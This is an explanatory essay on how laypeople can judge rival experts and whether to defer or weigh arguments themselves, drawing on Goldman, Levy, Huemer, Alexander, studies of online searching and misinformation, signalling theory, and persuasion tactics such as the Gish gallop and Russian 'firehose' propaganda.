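People who seem to be merely following an expert can still provide evidence if they choose carefully whom to follow. This is one reason to take the number of people who agree more seriously. Suppose half of all supposed experts are right 90% of the time and the other half are guessing. If an expert of unknown quality endorses a claim that had a 50% chance of being true, the chance rises to 70%. Now suppose a follower adopts the opinions of good experts 80% of the time and those of guessers 20% of the time. Learning that this follower agrees raises the chance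 to 82%, although the follower never examined the claim. This is consistent with Goldman's formula, because such a follower is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

A second follower who joined only because the first one did would add no new information. Economists call a series of such choices an *information cascade*: people copy those before them, so the crowd grows but adds little new information. Coady uses this work to explain what he thinks is right in Goldman's principle.

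Worsnip reports the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's reply to Goldman that experts do at least some checking of each other's work before they pass it on, so each additional opinion usually adds some evidence. Levy answers that laypeople cannot judge how much checking experts have done. A biologist rightly accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and the right amount of trust differs between fields. People who dispute climate science exploit laypeople's difficulty in judging this by accusing climate scientists of groupthink. Still, near-unanimity is strong evidence in a field whose members gain by catching each other's mistakes, while a small majority is weak evidence.

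### Looking up credentials

A degree, licence or prize is usually easy to look up. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have learned the methods and accepted the basic claims the examiners regard as sound. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

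Even in a sound field, laypeople can misread credentials. Guerrero describes sham institutions, professional ratings that rank nearly everyone as excellent, and people who present a qualification in one subject as if it covered another. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgement outside their own field. Such trespassing can be hard to recognise. William Happer, a physicist, denies that people are causing climate change, and one philosopher has called him a trespasser. But as Levy points out, climate science draws heavily on physics, so a layperson cannot conclude much from Happer's job title.

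Credentials are most useful for ruling out people who have none. Both sides of a long-running dispute usually have them. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who supported people casting doubt on established science. Asking a third expert to rate two others may not help either, since the layperson then has to decide whether to trust the third.

### Asking what the expert stands to gain

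If one of two experts has a clear reason to mislead, and nothing else separates them, Goldman thinks a layperson should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs.

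Guerrero argues that philosophers have underestimated how often experts have such motives. He uses the term *strategic expertise contexts* for situations in which one person knows much more than another, both of them know this, and their interests differ enough to give the less informed person some reason for doubt. His examples include salespeople, lawyers, politicians seeking votes, and doctors explaining why a treatment went badly. A layperson in this position may need to answer four questions:

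- Is this person an expert at all?
- Is she more of an expert than her rival?
- Does she believe what she is saying?
- Is this particular statement likely to be true?

A surgeon's qualifications help with the first two questions but hardly with the third, and even an honest expert can be mistaken. Disclosing conflicts of interest may not help much either. If every surgeon the patient could ask earns more by operating, the patient gains little from hearing each of them admit it.

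Accusations of bias are also easy to return. When critics point out who funds climate sceptics, the sceptics reply that scientists depend on grants and want prestige. Levy does not think the two sides face the same pressures, but he doubts that someone unsure whom to trust could compare those pressures. A bias that affects a whole field is even harder to detect. Goldman suggests, for instance, that researchers competing for funds might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, in which case their agreement would offer no reassurance.

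Incentives can sometimes give an expert a reason to be right. Guerrero tells of officials at China Southern Airlines who were responsible for protecting its computers from the date-related failures many people feared in 2000. They were on a plane as the new year began. He notes that such arrangements work only if laypeople can recognise a failure, and that badly chosen targets can backfire, as when executives whose pay depends on the share price commit fraud to raise it.

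### Checking the track record

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence. He argues that laypeople can check some of an expert's past answers without sharing the expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some way of knowing that other people lack, and a layperson can conclude this without understanding the method.

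Repairs work similarly. A driver may have no idea why the car won't start, but can see that it starts after the mechanic replaces a part. Goldman adds that many such questions have a huge number of possible answers, so a correct one is unlikely to be a guess. But lucky records are common when the questions are easy to guess. Someone who guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right. If 1,000 people guess, there is a 62% chance that at least one will have a perfect record, and that person is likely to attract attention.

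Goldman thinks a layperson can also reasonably infer that people are competent if experts with proven records train or vouch for them. This would give credentials and expert agreement a basis that does not itself depend on taking an expert's word.

Often, though, there is no usable record. Jurors cannot investigate the witnesses they hear. Guerrero adds that a layperson ideally needs a record of an expert's honesty as well as their success, and that both are hard to find for most experts. Records are also ambiguous for credence goods such as car repairs. Levy points out that finding out whether a mechanic replaces too many brake pads would require randomly assigning many drivers to mechanics and comparing the results.

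Laypeople cannot tell whether an expert's prediction was right when researchers still dispute what happened. In the pandemic, economists and epidemiologists disagreed about whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Levy describes conflicting findings even about past recessions, which might have offered some guidance on the harm. One study linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another linked it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but there is also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions.

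Using track records too early can also make a whole community less accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin, updated her beliefs with more or less care, and could see how well everyone's past predictions had turned out. When the scientists also moved their beliefs towards those of colleagues with the best records, they were less accurate on average than when they worked alone, and prestige became a much weaker sign of accuracy.

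This happened because some scientists were lucky early on, and their mistakes spread. Everyone's beliefs then became so similar that it was hard to tell the better scientists from the worse by their later predictions. Listening to each other greatly improved the scientists' accuracy when they waited 50 rounds before doing so. The simulation leaves out most of what real scientists do, and Huang discusses a similar model with more optimistic results. But the simulation still gives laypeople a reason to be wary of experts who owe their fame to a few early successes.

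### Anderson's case for optimism

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that citizens can mostly decide what to believe about science by deciding whom to believe, and that a secondary education and access to the web are enough for this. She recommends four checks:

- *Expertise.* Scientists with a doctorate in the field count for more than those from other fields, active researchers count for more again, and recognised leaders count for most.
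- *Honesty.* Warning signs include conflicts of interest, plagiarism, faked data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- *Responsibility.* A responsible expert submits work to peer review, shares data and answers objections.
- *Consensus.* Laypeople should suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree, and then accept what they agree on, even if a few dissent. Surveys of experts, reviews of research and statements by scientific academies can reveal a consensus.

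Anderson uses an imaginary exchange to show that some judgements about whom to trust take little knowledge. Someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils of intermediate forms between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original claim. A reader who knows no biology can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist. Anderson thinks people fail to make such judgements mainly because of misleading news reports, a lack of contact with people who disagree, and a tendency to judge facts by their own group's values.

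Her advice works well for someone who trusts scientific institutions and wants to know what they have concluded, but it is less likely to help someone who does not trust them. Worsnip notes that her criteria mostly concern status, so they will not persuade a person who believes that those institutions favour researchers who affirm climate change. Guerrero doubts that the web is a good enough source, since its information about individual experts is patchy and often comes from the experts themselves. Some of the checks also take more than a quick search. Few people with a secondary education could detect faked data or judge whether a survey of experts was fair.

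The checks would have been particularly hard to apply in Ghana in 2015, after an Ebola epidemic in nearby countries. The Food and Drugs Authority had approved trials of two Ebola vaccines, but the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences objected that one of the trials was unsafe. Both bodies had relevant experts, but they spoke as institutions, so the public could not easily rank the individuals behind each statement. Most Ghanaians got their news from local radio or television, and a rumour was circulating that the trials would spread the virus. Parliament suspended the trials and allowed them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

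### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen explains that how well a layperson can judge experts also depends on the field. Some fields are *obvious*, meaning that an average adult can assess their results. Anyone can test a self-proclaimed axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing to a target. Most people cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the field and the qualifications it awards.

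Other fields are *subtle*, such as number theory, where a layperson cannot tell a good proof from nonsense. But a subtle field may have links to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and laypeople can see that nuclear reactors work, so they have indirect evidence that particle physicists know what they are doing.

Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a *cognitive island*. He thinks that morality and art are likely examples, and that philosophy and macroeconomics may be too. A complete beginner cannot recognise an expert in such a field. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has argued that moral experts are useless because only people who don't need their advice can identify them.

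Nguyen disagrees, because most people who seek advice already know something. If a friend keeps pointing out details in music that a fairly good listener missed but can then hear for himself, he can reasonably conclude that she has a better ear. But this works only if his own ear is good enough. Someone with bad judgement will tend to choose advisers with the same faults. Their agreement makes him more confident, so he adopts more of their views and uses those views to choose his next advisers. A libertarian might count the agreement of libertarian economists as confirmation and dismiss Marxist economists as misguided, and a Marxist might do the reverse.

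Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It can form even among honest people who seek advice and check it as carefully as they can. In an obvious field, a crash or a failed prediction could expose the mistake, but on a cognitive island people can only check their faulty judgement by using that same judgement. Listening to everyone equally would avoid the echo chamber, but in a simulation that Nguyen cites, doing so led people towards the truth only if confident people also tended to be right.

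Nguyen does not try to prove that perfect islands exist, and it is uncertain whether they do. But many fields are at least partly isolated. He suggests that high-end finance before the mortgage crash was a "cognitive swamp" because outsiders found its results so hard to check. The crash eventually gave them a test, but too late to be useful.

### Should philosophers abandon the problem?

Levy proposes abandoning the search for criteria that would let laypeople choose between rival experts. He accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people use them, but argues that people on both sides of a dispute use them in much the same way. One person trusts a scientific academy and therefore the researchers it honours, while another distrusts the academy and trusts a rival organisation's experts. In his view, people can use the criteria to extend trust from one source to another,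 but not to show whether the original trust was justified.

To do more than this, a layperson would have to judge whether scientists depend on each other too much, or whether a grant distorts research the way tobacco money did. Levy argues these are questions for experts. A biologist who overrules economists on economics is probably unreliable, and Levy sees no reason to expect better of a layperson who tries to settle a dispute among economists. He would rather make the signs of expertise more trustworthy than teach laypeople to read them. Trade associations and regulation played a similar role in commerce, helping people buy from strangers when they could no longer rely on personal reputation.

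This is convincing for disputes like the one over climate change, but less so as a general claim. Someone who sees an eclipse arrive when predicted does not need to trust an academy first. Levy replies that where such evidence exists, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. If so, the disputes philosophers discuss are an unrepresentative sample, mostly cases in which the easy tests have failed. Laypeople may choose well between experts much of the time without anyone noticing there was a problem. Levy's own advice is to "trust well", which he concedes may not be very useful.

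### Where is indirect evidence good enough?

The answer depends mainly on what a layperson can see of the experts' results.

| What laypeople can see | Examples | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Clear results that come soon and often | Weather forecasts, getting a car to start | A choice between individual experts |
| Results of the field as a whole, or of a field that relies on it | Aircraft design, particle physics | Trust in the field's consensus and qualifications, but not a choice between rivals within it |
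| Results that show up only in studies of many cases | Drugs that prevent heart attacks, the need for a repair | Trust in a consensus, if independent researchers check the studies and the layperson has reason to trust the institutions involved |
| No results that outsiders can recognise | Morality, art, perhaps macroeconomics | Very little for a beginner, and for others only as much as their own judgement deserves |

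The back pain patient's case belongs in the third row, so he can learn little from one person's recovery after the operation. He would do better to ask what independent reviews of the trials have concluded than to compare how confidently the two surgeons speak.

If the specialists who know those trials disagree, the philosopher Michael Huemer, whose view Worsnip describes, would advise the patient to suspend judgement, because a layperson probably can't answer a question that the experts couldn't. Even if the patient suspends judgement, he still has to decide whether to have the operation.

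## Is it better to weigh the arguments oneself or to defer?

A layperson could read the arguments and decide which are better, instead of choosing between experts. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes trying this as a young man with *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote the history of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that Alexander could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he read them, they were so devastating that he could not believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals then persuaded him that Velikovsky was right after all, and he changed his mind several more times as he read on.

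He escaped mainly by reading other unorthodox authors. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since most of these theories had to be false, Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he accepts what professors of archaeology say.

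*Epistemic learned helplessness* is Alexander's term for people's refusal to be moved by arguments in fields where they know that false arguments convince them as easily as true ones. If someone offers him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and keep his old opinion. He does this only in fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks people who lose most arguments are right to do it more widely, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until further research confirms them, since so many medical studies turn out to be wrong.

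### How much does a convincing argument prove?

Alexander justifies his refusal with probability. As with an expert's endorsement, finding an argument for a claim H convincing multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(convinced, if H is true) ÷ P(convinced, if H is false)

Suppose a reader finds 90% of arguments for true claims convincing. If he also finds 90% of arguments for false claims convincing, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a convincing argument should not change his belief. If he finds 75% of arguments for false claims convincing, the ratio is 1.2, and if he finds 18% convincing, it is 5. The table shows how likely a claim is to be true after one convincing argument.

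| Chance that H is true beforehand | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 12% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 83% |

A claim that contradicts settled scholarship might start at a probability of 1%. Even the reader with a ratio of 5 should doubt it after one convincing argument. Three independent arguments would take him past 50%, while the reader with a ratio of 1.2 would need 26. Arguments from a single book are seldom independent, because one author chose them all and they often rest on the same sources.

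An easily convinced reader learns more from an argument that fails to convince him than from one that succeeds. The reader with a ratio of 1.2 is unconvinced by 10% of arguments for true claims and 25% of arguments for false ones. If an argument fails to convince him, the odds that the claim is true therefore fall to 0.4 times what they were, which lowers a probability of 50% to 29%.

Alexander writes that he will not admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right, but the formula does not support this. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, so a claim that was 10% likely is still 10% likely, which may be enough to act on if the stakes are high. The formula also doesn't provide the starting figure. Alexander takes his from archaeologists, but someone who grew up among astrologers would take theirs from astrologers, and Alexander notes that in some circles the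 claim that astrology doesn't work is the one that sounds weird.

### Huemer's three strategies

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three ways for an ordinary person to approach a public controversy:

- *Credulity*: find out what most experts believe, and believe it.
- *Skepticism*: suspend judgement straight away.
- *Critical Thinking*: gather the arguments from all sides and assess them on their merits, giving no weight to who endorses them.

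Professors usually recommend weighing the arguments oneself. Huemer compares this to telling a friend with chronic stomach pains to diagnose himself, which Hardwig also thought unwise. If a person can use only one of two instruments, he should use the one that is right 80% of the time over the one that is right 60% of the time, even if the less reliable one is his own eyes.

Critical Thinking is not the best strategy whether the experts agree or disagree. If they agree, someone who thinks critically may reach their conclusion and gain nothing over Credulity, reach a different one and probably be wrong, or stay undecided and miss a truth he could have had. If they disagree, the best he can do is stay undecided, which Huemer would advise from the start, as with the back pain patient.

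Huemer also raises a problem for teachers who recommend critical thinking. Suppose a student passes a course in it, studies ethics thoroughly, and concludes that moral statements do not describe facts. Few professors would adopt this view on the student's word. But if they think the student can't use the method reliably, it is hard to see why they advise the student to rely on it.

One compromise is to weigh the arguments and also consult the experts. Suppose the experts are right 80% of the time and a layperson 60%, their errors are independent, and the two possible answers start out equally likely. When the experts and the layperson agree, their answer is 86% likely to be right. When they disagree, the experts' answer is still 73% likely to be right. The layperson's opinion therefore never changes which answer is more likely, but it changes how likely that answer is. That could matter to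 a patient who would have an operation only if it were at least 75% likely to be the right choice.

Huemer worries that people give their own impressions too much weight. If this layperson sided with himself in half of the disagreements, he would be right only 70% of the time and would have done better not to look at the evidence at all.

Huemer's argument is strong where experts agree and a layperson can tell that they do. But Credulity takes judgement too, because the layperson has to decide who the experts are, using the kinds of evidence Goldman lists. Huemer accepts two exceptions. Most personal decisions have no published expert consensus, so people have to think those through themselves. And a layperson may do better than experts who are too biased to weigh the evidence properly, provided he has good reason to think they are more biased than he is.

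In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for how reliably it produces true beliefs. Vaidya argues that its value lies instead in forming and using a critical identity. This may be a good reason to teach critical thinking, but it does not show that a student who uses it will be right more often about gun control.

### Should laypeople do their own research?

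People who reject official accounts of vaccines or the September 11 attacks often urge others to "do your own research". Levy (2022) reports in *Do your own research!* that many of them follow their own advice. Some online groups that opposed mask rules held tutorials on analysing county infection figures, and some banned links to other people's interpretations. Levy thinks such research helps to explain why they hold these views. Expertise is so narrow that a historian of Renaissance agriculture may be unable to judge a claim about the intellectual life of Renaissance cities. A layperson who reads competing accounts of how steel melts or viruses mutate is much worse placed, and will encounter plausible falsehoods she cannot refute. Even if she reaches the right belief, she may no longer be justified in holding it, because she knows of objections she cannot answer.

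*Playing the expert doing your own research as epistemic cosplay* (2023) gives much the same activity a less polite name, *epistemic cosplay*, and defines it as talking like an expert while repeating the arguments of experts one has picked by lay judgement. If that is right, much independent research is deference to badly chosen experts.

Levy does allow *shallow research*, consulting mainstream sources written for the public to find out whom to trust. Someone who comes across David Irving's denial of the Holocaust can read the Wikipedia article on Irving and a book by the historian Richard Evans, and does not need to search the German federal archives.

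He also thinks laypeople can study the evidence itself, if they aim to understand it rather than to find out who is right. Someone who can't confirm what climatologists say should first suspect that she has made a mistake, as should a pupil whose school experiment contradicts Hooke's law, or Polanyi and Prosch's layperson in the laboratory.

A reader with this attitude can still learn that the experts are wrong. Suppose she is 99% sure of an official account, and that her attempts to confirm it fail 60% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. One failure would lower her confidence to 98.5%, and ten independent failures would lower it to 63%. But repeated failures by one person are rarely independent, because the same gap in her training may cause all of them, so Levy asks for failures that are varied as well as numerous.

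Millar argues in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* that when scientists clearly agree, laypeople have an obligation to avoid unnecessary exposure to material that contradicts them. On his view, laypeople should not read an article that calls climate science unsettled, even if a climate scientist wrote it. Experts may read it because they know enough to spot its mistakes.

Millar relies on research into how falsehoods affect people who know little about a subject. In one experiment, people estimated the scientific consensus on climate change more accurately after reading that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Those who then read that there was no consensus lost all of that improvement. Corrections help only partly, and in many of the cases one study examined, their effect was no longer measurable after three days. Millar denies that his rule is dogmatic, since it rests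 on people recognising how vulnerable they are to falsehoods.

The evidence shows that reading false claims carries a risk, but not that laypeople can do nothing about it. Millar says that people largely avoid being influenced if they rate each statement's accuracy as they read, but he reserves this strategy for those who already know which statements are false. Yet judging statements on first reading also protected participants in Bell and colleagues' advertising experiment, who could not have known which claims about the invented brands were true. Millar's rule is also least likely to help the people he is most worried about, since a person who trusts a preacher over biologists will not stop listening to the preacher because biologists agree with each other.

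### What happened when people searched online?

Many campaigns against misinformation advise people to look things up. The US Surgeon General's Office has suggested searching online to judge whether news is true, according to *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*.

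Researchers picked popular new articles each day from mainstream and low-quality sites, and had roughly six professional fact-checkers rate each one. Participants then judged whether each article's central claim was true, with or without encouragement to search for more information. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to call false or misleading articles true.

| Experiment | Comparison | Age of the articles | Increase in false articles rated true |
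|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | Up to 48 hours | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The same people before and after searching | 3 to 6 months | 6.6 points |
| 4 (COVID-19 only) | The same people before and after searching | Up to 72 hours | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers | Up to 72 hours | 10.7 points |

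In the first experiment, the share of judgements that wrongly accepted a false article rose from about 30% to about 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected an article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed to "false".

The fifth experiment used a browser extension to record what Google showed people. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. Compared with people who had not searched, those who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe a false article, while those who saw only highly rated sites were neither more nor less likely to believe it. Participants chose their own search terms, so these groups may have differed in other ways, and the comparison does not prove that unreliable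 results caused the false beliefs.

The search terms probably mattered, though. One false article was about an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable outlets are unlikely to use. Aslett and colleagues call such a gap in reliable coverage a *data void*. Of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without it. About 9% of all searches repeated an article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned something unreliable, compared with 21% of the others.

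Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Whether searching helps therefore depends on how many of the articles people look up are true. On the first experiment's figures, it adds more true beliefs than false ones if at least 45% are true. In the second, where belief in true articles rose by only 2.1 points, at least 78% would have to be true. Most news that people read is true, but they may be more likely to look up stories that seem doubtful.

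The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, so the label "false" is less certain than it sounds. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose rating would have stayed the same if one checker had changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they report for the true-or-false measure. The researchers also told participants which articles to search for. People in the control groups who searched without encouragement were also more likely to believe false articles, but they may already have differed from those who didn't search.

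Other studies suggest that searching does not always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos less credible after searching the internet. They had not found the videos very credible before searching, which may have led them to look for criticism.

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed the searches from the fifth experiment. People who correctly identified a false article had made more searches on average (1.82 compared with 1.53), got results from better-rated sites and used fewer words from the headline in their searches. The researchers then gave 200 people one of four tips, or no tip, before they searched for information about a new misleading article. The tips did not significantly improve the quality of the results. Of those told to read all the search results before writing another query,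 78% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of those without a tip, but the researchers had not planned to test this difference and did not test it. Everyone in this study searched before judging an article, so the study cannot confirm or refute the original finding.

These experiments are good evidence that a quick search can leave people worse informed than no search. They are weaker evidence for deference, because the people who did not search judged the article unaided instead of deferring to experts. The people who did search were also untrained, and professional fact-checkers search differently, for instance by looking up the source first.

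### The case for thinking for oneself

People who defer to experts take on their mistakes as well as their knowledge. Levy concedes that before the Iraq war experts seemed to agree that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and that many findings in several sciences have failed to replicate. Experts can also have reasons to keep quiet that outsiders lack, such as needing to keep their access to official sources.

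If everybody deferred, nobody would discover such mistakes. Alexander admits that people who never adopt his own policy of epistemic learned helplessness are the only ones who can notice that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. Laypeople sometimes contribute. Levy describes how AIDS activists learned the language of virology and used it to make medical research more inclusive, and he expects Indigenous people to know things about land and medicinal plants that the recognised experts have missed. Even mistaken attacks have probably helped evolutionary theory and climate science by exposing gaps for experts to fill.

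Huemer would answer that a belief's benefit to society does not make it more likely to be true. People can also investigate an idea without believing it. A chemist can spend a year on a hypothesis that she thinks has a 5% chance of being right, and if enough people do this, they will find some errors without anyone believing anything rash. This works less well for amateurs, because few people will work unpaid for years on an idea they think is probably false.

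Weighing arguments oneself is also practice, and someone who never does it is unlikely to get better at it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) offers some support for this. Participants who discussed news with an AI system were 21 percentage points more accurate with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided judgements straight after a session were 15.3 points worse. Their unaided judgements before sessions did not change significantly, so the decline may reflect a temporary drop in vigilance rather than a loss of skill.

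But unguided practice can make matters worse. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. *Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) describes amateurs who have spent decades working on "solutions" and trying to persuade professionals that the proof is wrong. Levy advises aspiring experts to get well into their training before they trust their own research.

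The most serious objection to blanket refusal is that it shuts out true arguments along with false ones. This does little harm to people whose community is right, but it deprives everyone else of the main way to correct their beliefs. Ballantyne and colleagues learned from the historian Michael Gordin that Velikovsky discouraged his admirers from doing their own research and wanted them to defer to him, which an admirer following Alexander's policy would have done.

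Good arguments and expert opinion can also support the same wrong conclusion. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay had studied the history of compulsory sterilisation in the United States and found that its supporters made very convincing legal and scientific arguments. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether he had a better argument or simply refused to be persuaded. Weighing the arguments had led the other justices astray, and deferring to the experts of the day would have done the same.

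### How well does a person judge in a particular field?

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, Huemer and Levy both make exceptions, and when Ballantyne and colleagues ask whether people can do competent research, they answer "It depends." Their actual disagreement is over how well a given person can tell true arguments from false ones in a given field, which is the ratio in the formula above. Reading the arguments cannot help when the ratio is 1, but it provides good evidence when the ratio is 5.

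People must also know roughly what their ratio is, because overestimating or underestimating it can lead to large errors. Suppose a claim starts at 10%, and a reader finds two independent arguments for it convincing. If he thinks his ratio is 5 when it is 1, he will become 74% sure of a claim that is still only 10% likely. If he makes the opposite mistake, he will stay at 10% when he should be at 74%.

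Overconfidence is probably the more common mistake among beginners. Ballantyne and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning in which people learned to diagnose imaginary patients from symptoms that were informative but not conclusive. They began cautiously, but after a few diagnoses their confidence rose far above their accuracy. Someone who has read three books on ancient history may be similarly overconfident. Ballantyne and colleagues recommend asking "Am I competent enough to do this?" before starting, though they admit that a beginner may misjudge that too.

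A person can better judge whether to trust her own weighing of arguments by testing it. She can write down which arguments convince her before she looks up how the question turned out, and count how often she was right. Where no answer is available, she can deliberately read the best cases for several incompatible theories, as Alexander did by accident. If she reads six and finds them all convincing, she has fallen for at least five false ones. This test can reveal gullibility but can't prove good judgement, because a reader who rejects five of the six may have kept the wrong one.

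A good score in one setting may not carry over to another, even within the same field, because the ratio also depends on who is making the arguments. Textbook authors mostly try to get things right, and their mistakes are not designed to appeal to anyone. An advocate keeps the arguments that persuade people and drops the rest, whether or not the conclusion is true. A reader who can reliably spot a textbook's errors may therefore find the advocate's false arguments as convincing as true ones.

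## How do persuaders exploit these heuristics?

Advocates can also choose other cues for their effect, such as a title, a long list of reasons or a crowd of supporters. Whether an audience can keep relying on a cue depends on how hard it is for different people to produce. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analysed this for employers who cannot see how able applicants are before hiring them. He uses the word *signal* for a feature that applicants can change with money or effort, such as their education. Employers can learn about ability from a signal only if able applicants find it easier to acquire than others do. If it is equally hard for everyone, everyone has the same reason to acquire it.

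Suppose half of would-be financial advisers are competent, and a certificate brings its holder an extra £10,000 in business. Studying for it costs a competent person £7,500 and an incompetent one, who needs twice as long, £15,000. These figures keep the proportions of Spence's example. At these costs, only competent people get the certificate, but that could change if the costs did.

| | Cost if competent | Cost if incompetent | Who gets the certificate | Chance that a holder is competent |
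|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam | £7,500 | £15,000 | Competent people | 100% |
| Studying becomes half as expensive | £3,750 | £7,500 | Everyone | 50% |
| Examiners then double the workload | £7,500 | £15,000 | Competent people | 100% |
| Somebody sells the answers for £500 | £500 | £500 | Everyone | 50% |

In the second row, the certificate still takes incompetent people twice as much work, but the work is now light enough that they want it anyway, so customers learn nothing from it. Examiners can fix this by requiring more work. That no longer helps once the answers are for sale, because competent and incompetent people pay the same price for them however hard the exam is.

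In Spence's model, employers eventually learn how good their workers are and stop paying extra for a signal that doesn't predict it. Buyers of credence goods may never learn how good their purchases were, so a worthless cue can keep persuading them for years. Spence also notes that people who return to a market often can gain by building a reputation for accurate signals, but job applicants don't return often enough to benefit. A persuader who can open a new account under a new name has no such reputation to protect.

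AI systems have made long arguments cheap to produce, but persuaders were exploiting cheap cues long before that.

### More claims than anyone can answer

Duane Gish, of the Institute for Creation Research in the United States, was known for debating evolution with scientists in front of large audiences. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott, who ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a group that defends the teaching of evolution, named the "Gish gallop" after him. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) describes how a creationist using this method speaks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes far more errors than an opponent has time to correct.

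One of her examples is the claim that evolution did not happen because the biologist Stephen Jay Gould said the fossil record does not support gradual change. A creationist can say this in one sentence, but a biologist has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a scientist's fame does not make him right. If a debater makes a claim every 30 seconds for 45 minutes, and each takes two minutes to answer, an opponent with the same amount of time can answer only 22 of the 90 claims. Scott says listeners then think "Yeah, but" and ask about one of the unanswered claims.

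The gallop works on people who mistake a long case for a strong one, and on people who use Goldman's test of which expert can answer the other's objections. An unanswered objection counts against an expert who had time to answer it, but it is weak evidence when there were more objections than anyone could have answered. Under Scott's later definition, which NCSE quotes, the information may be "accurate or not", so a listener who checks one claim and finds it true still doesn't know whether the others are.

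Scott proposed debating one narrow topic at a time, with ten minutes for the first speaker, five for a rebuttal and two for a reply. She reports that the Institute refused whenever anyone offered it this format, which she takes as a sign of how much it depended on the gallop. But her evidence comes from her experience as a campaigner, and she doesn't measure how many minds the debates changed. She says that most of the audience usually supported the creationist already, and that some came by church bus. The gallop may have encouraged these people more than it converted anyone.

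A government can do something similar with many speakers and no time limit. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes Russian propaganda as high in volume, spread over many channels, rapid and indifferent to the truth. RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016) adds that the propagandists do not try to be consistent. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russian sources variously blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet, Ukrainian ground forces aiming at President Putin's aircraft, and air traffic controllers who had sent the airliner over a war zone. Dutch investigators found that a Buk missile had destroyed the airliner, and RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016) points out that Russian-backed rebels had boasted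 of getting a Buk system a few weeks earlier.

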